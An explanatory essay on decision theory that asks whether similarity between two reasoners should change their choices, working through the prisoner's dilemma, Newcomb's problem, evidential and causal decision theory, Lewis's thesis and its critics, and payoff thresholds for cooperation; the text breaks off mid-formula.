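# Whether Similarity Between Reasoners Should Change Their Decisions

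## How can my choice tell me what someone else will choose?

People who think alike often choose alike, even when they cannot communicate. Someone who knows this and faces the same decision as a similar person learns something about the other person's choice by making their own. Decision theorists, who study how people should choose given what they believe and want, have argued since the late 1960s about whether that knowledge should affect the choice. Much of the argument concerns two puzzles, the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem, and an imaginary case that combines them, in which a person plays against an exact copy of herself.

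Suppose a machine duplicates a woman, Ruth, atom for atom, and Ruth and her duplicate wake up in separate but identical rooms. Each must press one of two buttons, "cooperate" or "defect". They choose once and cannot communicate, and each cares only about her own money. The payoffs, in dollars, depend on both choices.

| | Duplicate cooperates | Duplicate defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth cooperates** | Ruth 3, duplicate 3 | Ruth 0, duplicate 5 |
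| **Ruth defects** | Ruth 5, duplicate 0 | Ruth 1, duplicate 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the first puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation. Albert Tucker later supplied the name, along with the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to confess. The exact payoffs don't matter as long as each player gets the most for defecting alone, less for mutual cooperation, less still for mutual defection, and the least for cooperating alone.

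Ruth can argue for defecting as follows. If the duplicate cooperates, Ruth gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the duplicate defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her in both cases, so she doesn't need to work out which one she is in. Her argument applies the principle of dominance, according to which a person should choose an option that is better in every possible state of the world. A "state" is whatever the outcome depends on besides her own act, which in this game is the duplicate's choice. Ruth needs to know only her own payoffs to make this argument, and can ignore the duplicate's payoffs and character.

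But Ruth can also reason that her duplicate is having the same thoughts at the same moment. Any reason that leads Ruth to press one button will lead the duplicate to press it too. If so, the two outcomes in the table where one gets 5 and the other gets 0 will not happen, which leaves only 3 each or 1 each. On this reasoning, cooperating looks like the obvious choice.

Two reasoners are certain to choose alike only under strict conditions. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), points out that if copies decide deterministically, two of them cannot choose differently in exactly the same situation. A discussion of the essay *Can you control the past* gives the example of a deterministic AI system and its perfect copy, which are far apart but receive identical inputs, down to the whiteboard and markers in the room. Ruth and her duplicate might choose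 differently if a fly landed on one of their tables, though such small differences would leave a match very likely.

### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of expected value

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the other puzzle in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. A person faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the person would take both. By dominance, the person should take both, since that yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Yet people who take only the opaque box can expect to find the million there. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100 about each kind of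 chooser, those who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000.

Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as settled when studying makes passing more likely. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states do not depend on the act. Ruth's button has no effect on the duplicate, so the duplicate's choice does not depend causally on hers. But it does depend on hers in another sense, because what she should expect the duplicate to do varies with what she does. Two theories of rational choice disagree about which kind of dependence matters.

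Both theories score an act by its expected value, which is an average of how good its possible outcomes are, weighted by probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the world is expected to be given that the act is done. Richard Jeffrey set out a theory of this kind in 1965. Its formula is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

where A is an act, S runs over the possible states, u measures how good an outcome is, and P(S | A) is the probability of the state given the act. That last quantity is an ordinary conditional probability: the probability that A and S are both true, divided by the probability of A.

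Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they can be expected to bring about. Its formula, in a version that Robert Stalnaker proposed in a letter of 1972, is

U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, S would obtain) × u(A and S)

When an act has no influence on a state, the probability in this formula is the probability of the state, and it is the same for every act. Other causal theorists write the formula differently, but their versions give the same advice in cases like Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who developed Stalnaker's idea in 1978, wrote that V measures an act's value as news and U measures how effectively it achieves the agent's goals.

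In Ruth's game, the evidential value of cooperating is 3 times the probability that the other player cooperates given that Ruth does. The evidential value of defecting is 1 plus 4 times the probability that the other player cooperates given that Ruth defects. (The 4 is the difference between the payoff of 5 for defecting alone and the payoff of 1 for mutual defection.) If the other player is an exact copy of Ruth, the first probability is 1 and the second is 0, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. An evidential decision theorist therefore tells Ruth to cooperate.

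The causal calculation needs only the probability that the duplicate cooperates, c. Cooperating is worth 3c dollars and defecting is worth 1 + 4c, so defecting is worth 1 + c dollars more, whatever c is. Since Ruth is sure that the two of them will match, c must equal her own probability of cooperating. If she is undecided and puts it at one half, cooperating is worth $1.50 and defecting is worth $3. Once she has resolved to defect, c falls to zero and the values become $0 and $1. A causal decision theorist in Ruth's place therefore expects to get $1 and believes that cooperating would have left her with nothing.

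Now suppose the person in the other room is an unrelated stranger, and Ruth knows of nothing that ties the stranger's choice to hers. She gives the stranger an even chance of cooperating, whichever button she presses. Both conditional probabilities then equal c, so the two formulas give the same numbers, and both theories recommend defecting.

| Other player | Evidential value of cooperating | Evidential value of defecting | Causal value of cooperating | Causal value of defecting |
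|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Unrelated stranger | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

Ruth should still defect if the stranger is known for generosity. With a 90 per cent chance that the stranger cooperates, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 4.6, on either theory. The evidential case for cooperating with the copy therefore rests on the difference between what Ruth should expect the copy to do if she cooperates and if she defects, not on the copy being generous.

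### What "correlated" means for a choice made once

Decision theorists describe Ruth's choice and her duplicate's as correlated. They mean that, given what she knows, Ruth should think her duplicate more likely to cooperate if she supposes that she will cooperate than if she supposes that she will defect. The word can mislead because in everyday statistics a correlation is a pattern in a record of many cases. For example, taller people tend to weigh more, which one can check by measuring a few thousand people. Ruth chooses once, so she has no such record to consult.

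One agent's choice can be evidence of another's even if the record of their past choices doesn't show it. Oesterheld notes that if two similar agents made the same decision over and over, an observer who tabulated the results would find no correlation between them. Suppose that Ruth and her duplicate played a hundred times and both cooperated every time. Since neither player's choice ever varied, the observer could not learn from the results what one does when the other defects. (Strictly, the usual correlation coefficient would be undefined, because calculating it would require dividing zero by zero.) But anyone who knew that they were copies, and did not know beforehand what they would choose, could infer either one's choice from the other's.

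A simpler example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a coin whose bias is unknown. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half land tails 90 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin without knowing which kind it is. Before any toss, the probability that the second toss will land heads is 50 per cent. If the first toss lands heads, that probability rises to 82 per cent, because the coin probably favours heads. If the first toss lands tails, it falls to 18 per cent.

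If we toss that one coin ten thousand times and it favours heads, about 90 per cent of tosses will land heads, whether the previous toss was heads or tails. The record will therefore contain no correlation between one toss and the next. The tosses are correlated for a person only until they learn which kind of coin came out of the bag.

Oesterheld imagines a game in which twenty participants are told that they think alike, and each sends in a decision by post. A postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting these decisions tells one participant that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Before hearing this, she could treat her own decision as evidence of what the others would choose. Afterwards, she learns almost nothing new about the others from her decision, even though they are as similar to her as before.

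Such a correlation can come from a shared cause, even if neither choice influences the other. In the bag example, the coin's bias affects both tosses. In what philosophers call medical Newcomb problems, an underlying condition causes both a disease and a habit, so the habit is a sign of the disease but doesn't contribute to it. Nozick used this structure in his 1969 article for a prisoner's dilemma between twin brothers. A shared gene inclines each brother towards defecting, the dominant action. When one brother defects, he gets evidence that he carries the gene, and therefore that his twin carries it and will defect too. Each inference adds some uncertainty, so a brother can be more confident that he has the gene than that his twin will act on it.

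Another source is a shared way of reasoning. Douglas Hofstadter, in a passage that Oesterheld quotes, remarks that schoolchildren work out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choosing it. A child who gets 39 has good reason to expect that a pupil at another school, whom she will never meet, will get 39 too. Even if they had both been taught the same faulty method, one child's wrong answer would be just as good a guide to the other's. Ruth and her duplicate are connected in both ways, since they both come from the woman who stepped into the machine and are now working through the same problem by the same route. Neither connection involves anything passing from one room to the other.

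The comparison with coins and sums is limited because Ruth decides which button to press, and so decides which piece of evidence she will get, whereas nobody decides how a coin will land. This is why people who agree about every probability in the case still disagree about what she should do.

Several writers noticed the connection between the two puzzles in the decade after Nozick's article. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, presented the dilemma as a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem, in which both players are assumed to be predictable instead of just one. Lawrence Davis argued in 1977 that under certain conditions the symmetry between two players makes cooperation rational even in a game played once. His argument drew a long series of replies, including *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners'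 Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, credited three predecessors and went further, arguing that the two puzzles are the same.

### Likeness, linked choices and reasons to act

With an exact copy, three questions look like one because answering one seems to answer them all. The questions are whether the two minds are alike, whether one person's choice is evidence about the other's, and whether that evidence gives either person a reason to choose differently.

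When two reasoners are alike, whether one's decision is informative about the other's depends on whether the features they share are the ones that settle this particular decision, and on what each already knows. It is therefore not enough to show that human beings have similar brains, or that two programs share most of their code. Lewis mentions a pair of prisoners who are alike in being likely to choose at random. Each could know this about the other and still learn nothing about the other's choice from her own. Choices can also be linked where there is little likeness, since Newcomb's predictor may be reliable without resembling the people whose choices it predicts.

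People can agree about everything else and still disagree about whether a link between two people's choices is a reason to act. Lewis was willing to suppose that two prisoners are as similar as one likes and certain that they will decide alike. He still thought each should defect, because nothing she did would change the other's choice.

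## Is a prisoner's dilemma between similar people a form of Newcomb's problem?

Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. He thought it a superficial difference that the dilemma has a second chooser where Newcomb's problem has a predictor. If he was right, the dispute over Newcomb's problem also bears on everyday decisions, since prisoner's dilemmas are, as he remarked, "deplorably common in real life". Brams had assumed that both players are predictable, but Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem even if the players resemble each other only slightly.

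### A dilemma with a thousand and a million dollars

Lewis first rewrites the dilemma using the sums from Newcomb's problem. Two prisoners sit apart, each facing a transparent box with $1,000 in it. Each can take the thousand or leave it, and if one leaves it, the other receives $1,000,000 in an opaque box. Taking the thousand is therefore defecting, and leaving it is cooperating.

| | You leave your thousand | You take your thousand |
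|---|---|---|
| **I leave mine** | I get $1,000,000, you get $1,000,000 | I get $0, you get $1,001,000 |
| **I take mine** | I get $1,001,000, you get $0 | I get $1,000, you get $1,000 |

My winnings in this table exactly match those in Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any two positive sums produce a prisoner's dilemma in this way, as long as the prize each player can give the other is larger than the prize each can take.

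Lewis then describes my situation in three conditions, which I paraphrase in the voice of one prisoner:

1. I can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it.
3. I get the million if and only if you leave your thousand.

Newcomb's problem meets the first two conditions but changes the third, so that the person gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave the thousand. Lewis loosens the word "predicts" in stages to show that this difference is inessential.

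### From a predictor to a partner

The prediction need not come before the choice. Lewis notes that in English a new theory can get credit for "predicting" things that scientists had already observed. Newcomb's problem requires that the chooser cannot influence the prediction. Filling the box in advance ensures this, but the process that decides whether she gets the million could also run during or after her choice, as long as it is unaffected by what she chooses.

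Nobody has to make a prediction in Newcomb's problem, either. A computer might run some process and, depending on the result, trigger a machine that puts money in the box. Or people might fill the box according to the result without thinking of it as a sign of what the chooser will do. Her decision would be the same in either case. Lewis therefore replaces the prediction with a "potentially predictive process", one whose outcome could justify a prediction whether or not anyone makes it.

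Lewis thinks the best example of such a process is simulation. To find out whether I will take my thousand, someone could make a replica of me, put it in a replica of my situation and see what it does. The replica's choice could support a prediction about mine even if nobody observed it. Lewis allows the replica to be a duplicate of my body, a small working model, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus. Even a less reliable replica may have some predictive power.

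The most readily available replica of me is another person in the same position, such as my fellow prisoner. Suppose I get my million when my replica leaves his thousand. If you are my replica, then I get my million when you leave your thousand, which is the third condition of the prisoner's dilemma and completes the argument.

Most of the later criticism concerns this last step. A replica built to predict me is plainly a kind of predictor, but a fellow prisoner is just another person, perhaps not very like me. It isn't obvious that his choice predicts mine well enough for the comparison to hold.

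### How good a replica must the partner be?

Lewis answered with a calculation. He defined "average estimated reliability" as the average of two probabilities, as the player judges them: the probability that the two prisoners match given that she takes her thousand, and the probability that they match given that she leaves it. Call the probability of a match *a* if she leaves it and *b* if she takes it. By the evidential formula,

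value of leaving = *a* × 1,000,000

value of taking = (1 − *b*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Leaving the thousand has the higher value when *a* + *b* − 1 is greater than 0.001, or equivalently when the average of *a* and *b* is greater than 0.5005. More generally, if *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, the average has to exceed (1 + *r*)/2. If the second half-million would mean less to someone than the first, *r* is a little more than 0.001 and the threshold rises slightly. Causal decision theory recommends taking the thousand at every level of reliability, so the two theories disagree above this threshold.

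A probability only slightly above 50 per cent is enough to pass the threshold. If a player thinks that her partner will match her with a probability of 50.1 per cent, whichever option she chooses, then by the evidential formula leaving the thousand is worth $501,000 and taking it is worth $500,000.

We can state the same condition using the correlation strength, Δ, which we define as the probability that the other player cooperates given that I do, minus the probability that they cooperate given that I do not. In the notation above, Δ = *a* − (1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − 1. For Lewis's sums, evidential decision theory recommends cooperating when Δ is more than 0.1 percentage points. Games like Ruth's, in which the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does, need a different formula.

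Lewis's test averages a partner's reliability over the two choices, so a partner can pass it while predicting one of them badly. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, considers a predictor who is right about 20 per cent of those who leave the thousand and 90 per cent of those who take it. The average is .55, which is above the threshold. By the evidential formula, leaving the thousand is worth $200,000 and taking it is worth $101,000. But someone who leaves it believes they have an 80 per cent chance of getting nothing. Neal suspects that some supposed followers of evidential decision theory would balk at this in Newcomb's problem, but would be readier to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where the probabilities and expected values are the same.

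Lewis thought that even perfectly matched prisoners should defect, so he did not offer his result as an argument for cooperating with people like oneself. His calculation shows only when the two theories recommend different choices.

Lewis concedes in a footnote that causal and evidential decision theory do not conflict in every prisoner's dilemma. They agree if the prisoners are too unlike each other, if both are likely to choose at random, or if the smaller prize is worth too large a fraction of the larger. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici 2023) gives an example in which the prizes are $1,000 and $1,100. The theories then disagree only if one prisoner's choice predicts the other's with a reliability above .9545, and few people would expect a stranger's choice to match their own that reliably.

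Lewis still held that a case without conflict could count as a version of Newcomb's problem, because it meets his conditions. This makes his thesis more general but less interesting. If I am certain that your choice is no evidence about mine, it is hard to justify calling your choice a potentially predictive process. Even if we call it one, nothing that made Newcomb's problem puzzling remains, since the same choice is rational under every theory.

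### Matching without a link

Jordan Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that not every prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. His paper focuses on players who are almost certain that they will choose alike, and he argues that this near-certainty can come from a source that does not make their dilemma a Newcomb problem.

Suppose that Ruth is 99 per cent sure that she will defect. She is also 99 per cent sure that her partner will, because several people have told her that he always does. She regards the two choices as independent, so the probability that they match is just over 98 per cent. Yet if she supposes that she will cooperate, she should still be 99 per cent sure that he will defect. Her choice is no evidence about his, so under both theories she should defect.

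According to Badici, Sobel expressed the difference in two conditions. A prisoner's dilemma of the near-certain kind requires only that

P(we choose alike) ≈ 1

whereas a near-certain Newcomb problem requires both

P(the other defects | I defect) ≈ 1 and P(the other cooperates | I cooperate) ≈ 1.

Psychological twins, who think alike, satisfy all of these conditions. Ruth and her partner satisfy the condition for the dilemma but not the one for Newcomb's problem, because the last probability is only 1 per cent.

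Badici accepts Sobel's example but denies that it refutes Lewis. On Badici's reading, a good replica is a partner who reasons as the player does. Ruth's partner merely happens to be likely to reach the same decision. Lewis never claimed that every pair of players who are almost certain to make the same choice face a Newcomb problem with an almost perfect predictor.

Lewis's measure supports this reply. In the example, Ruth puts the probability of a match at .99 if she defects and .01 if she cooperates. The average is one half, so the case falls below his threshold, as it should. Sobel's example does show, however, that a high match rate (the share of pairs who make the same choice) does not by itself mean that either player's choice is evidence about the other's.

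A player might also know too much about herself for her choice to be informative. Suppose a shared cause gives both prisoners an inclination to take the money. If Ruth has already noticed this inclination in herself, taking the money gives her no further evidence about her partner. Philosophers say that the inclination "screens off" her choice from his. The philosopher Arif Ahmed answered this objection in a 2014 book, in a passage Neal quotes. He suggested that the prisoners might share a way of deliberating whose result depends partly on chance. Ruth could then know all her initial beliefs and desires, and every inclination she has along the way, and still not know what she will decide. She finds out only by deciding, so her decision remains evidence about her partner's. This answer works for players who believe they share such a process. Ahmed grants that players who think they share only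 an inclination are in a different position.

### Does likeness remove the dilemma?

José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that Lewis's comparison defeats itself, because the belief that would make a prisoner's dilemma a Newcomb problem would also stop it being a prisoner's dilemma. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser is confident that she will get the million if and only if the predictive process comes out in her favour. For a prisoner to be in the same position, she must be confident that her partner's choice will match the outcome of the predictive process, and so that her partner is similar enough to simulate her. But then she can no longer take seriously the two outcomes in which one prisoner cooperates and the other defects. Bermúdez thinks that a player who has dismissed two of the four possible outcomes is no longer facing a prisoner's dilemma.

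This description fits a game against an exact copy, where mismatched choices are impossible, but not the cases that interested Lewis. With a partner whose reliability is 50.1 per cent, the players fail to match 49.9 per cent of the time, so all four outcomes remain possible and the two theories still disagree. Badici's main objection is that Bermúdez assumes the players must be highly confident that they are alike, when Lewis had explicitly said that a very unreliable replica would be enough. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also concluded that Bermúdez's argument is unsound.

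Bermúdez treats "my partner leaves his thousand" and "the process predicts that I leave mine" as two separate facts, so Lewis must show that each holds whenever the other does. Badici thinks Lewis doesn't have to show this. Lewis's condition says that the million depends on *some* potentially predictive process, and my partner's choice is itself such a process. The rule that I get the million if and only if my partner leaves his thousand therefore implies Lewis's condition, just as "Anna has the key" implies that somebody has the key.

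The inference is valid only if the partner's choice does have predictive value, and the evidential calculation applies to a player only if she believes that it does. When a referee pressed him on this, Badici answered that prisoners know they are both rational beings in symmetrical circumstances, and that this knowledge is enough. This is the weakest part of his defence, because it is disputed whether two people's rationality makes one's choice a guide to the other's. A player who doubts that it does can know all the rules of the game without thinking of her partner as a predictor.

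In another reply, Mark Thomas Walker questioned why the loss of the two outcomes should matter. He objected that Bermúdez's criticism assumes the prisoner's dilemma is harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem. If the two are equally hard, turning the dilemma into a Newcomb problem makes it no easier. Walker in effect challenged Bermúdez to say what makes the dilemma harder.

### Is the predictor a player?

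Bermúdez argued in 2015 that a prisoner's dilemma cannot be a form of Newcomb's problem, because the two involve different kinds of choice. In a parametric choice, such as whether to carry an umbrella, the agent's own act is the only thing that depends on anyone's decision, and the rest of the situation is fixed. In a strategic choice, what is rational for each person depends on what is rational for the other. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard example of a strategic choice, but Bermúdez argued that Newcomb's problem is parametric.

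He gave three reasons for denying that the predictor is a player. The predictor practically knows what the chooser will do, whereas players in a game must act without knowing what the others will do. It does not really choose, because the chooser's act determines what it does. And it has no preferences among the outcomes. Badici disputes all three. A reliable predictor need not know what will happen, and Lewis's version does not even require much reliability. The chooser's act does not cause the prediction, so it can't determine the prediction in any sense that would stop the predictor from choosing. And someone whose business is prediction presumably prefers being right to being wrong.

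The reply about preferences makes Newcomb's problem look more like a game, but not much more like a prisoner's dilemma. A predictor who cares only about accuracy is just as happy to predict two boxes correctly as one, whereas both players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Sobel argues in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* that the chooser and the predictor must both prefer a correctly predicted choice of one box to a correctly predicted choice of two. Only some versions of the story meet this condition.

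Lewis's thesis, however, is that each prisoner faces the same decision as Newcomb's chooser, which does not require the predictor to be a second prisoner with interests of her own. A prisoner's partner does have preferences and is reasoning about her, but these facts matter to her only as evidence of what he will choose. Walker (2015), in *Rejoinder to Bermúdez on Lewis, Newcomb's Problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued that the distinction between strategic and parametric choice cannot justify rejecting Lewis's view. Neal calls the dispute merely terminological, since it does not affect what the two prisoners should do or whether the theories give them conflicting advice.

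This seems right about the conflict between theories, but the distinction could still matter to someone trying to work out Δ. Newcomb's chooser can consult the predictor's record, while a prisoner has to think about how her partner reasons, and he may be trying to work out how she reasons.

### Real dilemmas and reasons for cooperating

Lewis hoped to use everyday prisoner's dilemmas to answer people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too fanciful to teach anything. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, objects that most everyday dilemmas are repeated. For example, two countries set tariffs year after year, and two firms keep adjusting their prices in response to each other. A player who always defects in repeated dilemmas may do badly, so applying Lewis's advice to defect in a single round would be a mistake there.

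The observation about everyday life is sound, but it weakens the use Lewis made of his thesis more than the thesis itself. When the same players meet again, what one does today can influence what the other does tomorrow. Lewis's second condition, that my choice has no effect on whether I get the million, then fails for the series as a whole, and a causal decision theorist can have ordinary reasons to cooperate. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, accepts Lewis's comparison and draws matching conclusions for both puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, one should take both boxes if the problem arises once, and one box if it will repeat indefinitely.

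Woodward also notes that Nozick's predictor has a long record of success, including past predictions about the chooser herself. Prisoners who meet once have no such record of each other. Lewis's argument doesn't require a record, but a prisoner without one must base her estimate of reliability on something else.

Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, raises a different doubt, about why cooperation appeals to us. Lewis said that people who cooperate with like-minded partners hold the same opinion as people who take one box. Hurley suggests that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is attractive because the players together can bring about an outcome they agree on, not because of any evidence about the partner. Newcomb's problem involves no such joint power, and Hurley thinks that people who find one-boxing attractive may be assuming, naturally but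 wrongly, that it does. If Hurley is right, a person's willingness to cooperate is poor evidence that she accepts evidential decision theory. The calculation that led to .5005 is unaffected, because it concerns what the theory recommends and not what motivates people.

### Predicting a person or predicting a type

The most recent detailed discussion is by Neal, a statistician, who agrees with Lewis that the two theories conflict in prisoner's dilemmas but thinks Lewis chose the wrong version of Newcomb's problem for the comparison. Neal's prisoners are two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each authorised a payment of a million dollars to the other. On the morning of the payment, each discovers that she could cancel her payment and pay herself a thousand dollars instead. The payoffs are the same as Lewis's.

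Newcomb's predictor examines a particular person and predicts what she will do, but Sue doesn't examine Alice or predict her choice. If Sue's choice is a guide to Alice's, it is an equally good guide to what any other embezzler of the same type would do. Neal therefore compares the dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the opaque box holds the million if more than half of some population would take one box. Nobody has predicted the individual chooser's decision. Her choice tells her something about the box only because she belongs to the population and her choice is a small sample of it.

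On Neal's model, Alice's choice is evidence about Sue's because Alice does not know what fraction of people like her would cooperate. Suppose she knows about as much as she would after watching ten such people, five of whom cooperated, and so gives Sue a 50 per cent chance of cooperating. If Alice cooperates, she should raise that to about 54.5 per cent, and if she defects, she should lower it to about 45.5 per cent. The difference, Δ, is 9 percentage points, some ninety times what evidential decision theory requires for cooperation to be the better choice given these payoffs. Δ shrinks as she learns more, and falls below that threshold once her knowledge is equivalent to having watched about a thousand people, evenly divided. If she knew the exact fraction, and that each person chose independently, she would learn nothing about Sue's choice from her own.

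Neal's comparison also shows that the two problems can differ in which choosers do better. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box generally leave richer than people who take two. But if embezzlers are paired at random from a single population, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average. Cooperators can come out ahead only if the population contains groups with different habits and people meet partners from their own group. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one in which 90 per cent cooperate and one in which 10 per cent do. Most cooperators belong to the first group and most defectors to the second, so cooperators average $820,000 and defectors $181,000.

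Alice may not know which of these worlds she is in. Because she is uncertain about people like her, cooperating can be good news given what she knows, even if cooperators do slightly worse than defectors in the population she actually belongs to. Neal concludes that she should defect in either case, because she has no control over which group she belongs to. An evidential decision theorist will reply that she should base her decision on what her choice indicates, given what she knows.

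Both sides can accept a conditional version of Lewis's thesis. If a player believes that her partner's choice is linked to hers strongly enough, given the payoffs, and that neither choice affects the other, then causal and evidential decision theory imply different choices for her, as they do in Newcomb's problem. This condition depends on what the players believe, so two strangers who wrongly think they are alike can meet it, and identical twins may not if they have never heard of each other.

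## How alike must two people be before the correlation changes the best choice?

A causal decision theorist defects even against an exact copy of herself, so no degree of similarity changes her choice. An evidential decision theorist cooperates once the correlation between the two choices is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on the payoffs.

Game theorists label the four payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma with letters. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate and P, the punishment, if both defect. In Ruth's game, T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0.

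Suppose a player thinks that the other will match her choice with probability p, whichever choice she makes. By the evidential formula,

value of cooperating = p × R + (1 − p) × S

value of defecting = p × P + (1 − p) × T

Cooperating has the higher value when p × (R − P) is greater than (1 − p) × (T − S), which rearranges to

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

*The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* (Fischer and Savranevski, 2023) derives this threshold, which Fischer has also used to predict how people play in experiments. R − P is the advantage of matching by cooperating over matching by defecting. T − S is the advantage of being the defector when the two choices differ. For Ruth, T − S is $5 and R − P is $2, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 2), or about 71 per cent. If she thinks a match is 80 per cent likely, cooperating is worth $2.40 and defecting $1.80.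 At 60 per cent, cooperating is worth $1.80 and defecting $2.60.

In any prisoner's dilemma T − S is larger than R − P, so the threshold is always above one half. It is close to one half when mutual cooperation is worth nearly as much as the temptation payoff, as with Lewis's sums, and close to 1 when mutual cooperation is hardly better than mutual defection. Fischer and Savranevski point out that the same opponent can therefore be similar enough to make cooperation the better choice in one game but not in another. In the game of chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, the threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

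### When cooperating has a fixed cost

The formula assumes that a match is equally likely whichever choice the player makes. To drop that assumption, let x be the probability that the other cooperates given that I do, and y the probability that the other cooperates given that I defect. The correlation strength Δ is x − y. In Ruth's game, cooperating is worth 3x and defecting is worth 1 + 4y, so she should cooperate when

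Δ > (1 + y) / 3

The Δ Ruth needs for cooperating to be the better choice rises with y, because defecting gains her $2 against a cooperator but only $1 against a defector. If she is sure that the other will defect when she does, any Δ above one third is enough. If she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the other will cooperate when she defects, Δ has to exceed .42. If that chance is 50 per cent or more, she can never do better by cooperating, even if her cooperating would guarantee the other's.

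The condition is simpler when cooperating costs the same whatever the other player does. Suppose that cooperating costs me c and gives the other player b. Cooperating is then worth b × x − c to me, and defecting is worth b × y. Cooperating is better when Δ × b is greater than c, or equivalently when

Δ > c/b

Payoffs of this kind are "additively separable", meaning that each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player's act. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) includes a version of the prisoner's dilemma with this structure.

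Lewis's game has this structure too, with c = $1,000 and b = $1,000,000. The condition matches Lewis's, which is that average estimated reliability must exceed (1 + r)/2, because his r is c/b and his average equals (1 + Δ)/2. The formula in T, R, P and S also agrees. With T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, it gives (b + c)/2b, which equals (1 + c/b)/2, or .5005 for Lewis's dollar amounts.

The next table assumes that a match is equally likely after either choice, so that Δ is 2p − 1.

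| Game | Match probability needed | Δ needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's $1,000 and $1,000,000 | .5005 | .001 |
| Ruth's game (5, 3, 1, 0) | .714 | .429 |
| Payoffs of 3, 2, 1, 0 | .750 | .500 |
| Badici's $1,000 and $1,100 | .9545 | .909 |

Biologists use the same inequality to explain how altruism can evolve. In *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, Skyrms (2002) considers animals that meet in pairs, where a cooperator loses fitness c to give its partner a benefit b. If animals tend to meet others with the same strategy, he argues, the right way to calculate a strategy's expected fitness is Jeffrey's formula for evidential value. Cooperation then spreads when b, multiplied by the difference between a cooperator's and a defector's chances of meeting a cooperator, exceeds c. This is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton. In one of Hamilton's examples,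 c is 1, b is 2 and the partners are siblings. A rare dominant gene makes its carriers cooperate, so a cooperator has a one in two chance of meeting another and a defector has almost none. The difference is one half, which equals c/b, so the two strategies do equally well.

This agreement does little to support the evidential side of the debate about rational choice. Skyrms's probabilities are proportions of actual pairings, and he asks which strategy leaves more descendants. A causal decision theorist can accept the whole calculation and still deny that an individual should use it to choose.

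With more than one other player the requirement gets easier to meet. Suppose there are N others, each of whom receives b if I cooperate, while I pay c only once. If each is more likely by Δ to cooperate given that I do, I should expect N × Δ more cooperators, each worth b to me. Cooperating is better when

N × Δ × b > c

If Δ varies across players, its average takes its place. The result also holds if the other players' choices are correlated with each other, because expected values add even when the quantities aren't independent.

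In the game that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, 20 participants each choose between giving $2 to every other participant and taking $5 for themselves. With 19 others, Δ has to exceed 5/38, or about .13, for cooperation to be the better choice. With only two others, cooperation could never be the better choice, because even if both cooperated, a participant would receive only $4 from them. With three others, Δ would have to exceed .83. The threshold falls as the number of participants grows, which is why some writers think weak correlations could matter in very large populations.

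### A high match rate can mislead

In Sobel's example, Ruth's partner always defects. Suppose instead that he always cooperates, because he has promised his church he will, and Ruth knows that he keeps his promises. He will match her whenever she cooperates, but x and y are both 1, so Δ is 0. Ruth gets $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating.

The same thing can happen across a whole population. Imagine many pairs of people in which a share q of all the individuals cooperate and a share m of the pairs match. If a chooser regards her own pair as a random one from this population, then

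Δ = 1 − (1 − m) / (2q(1 − q))

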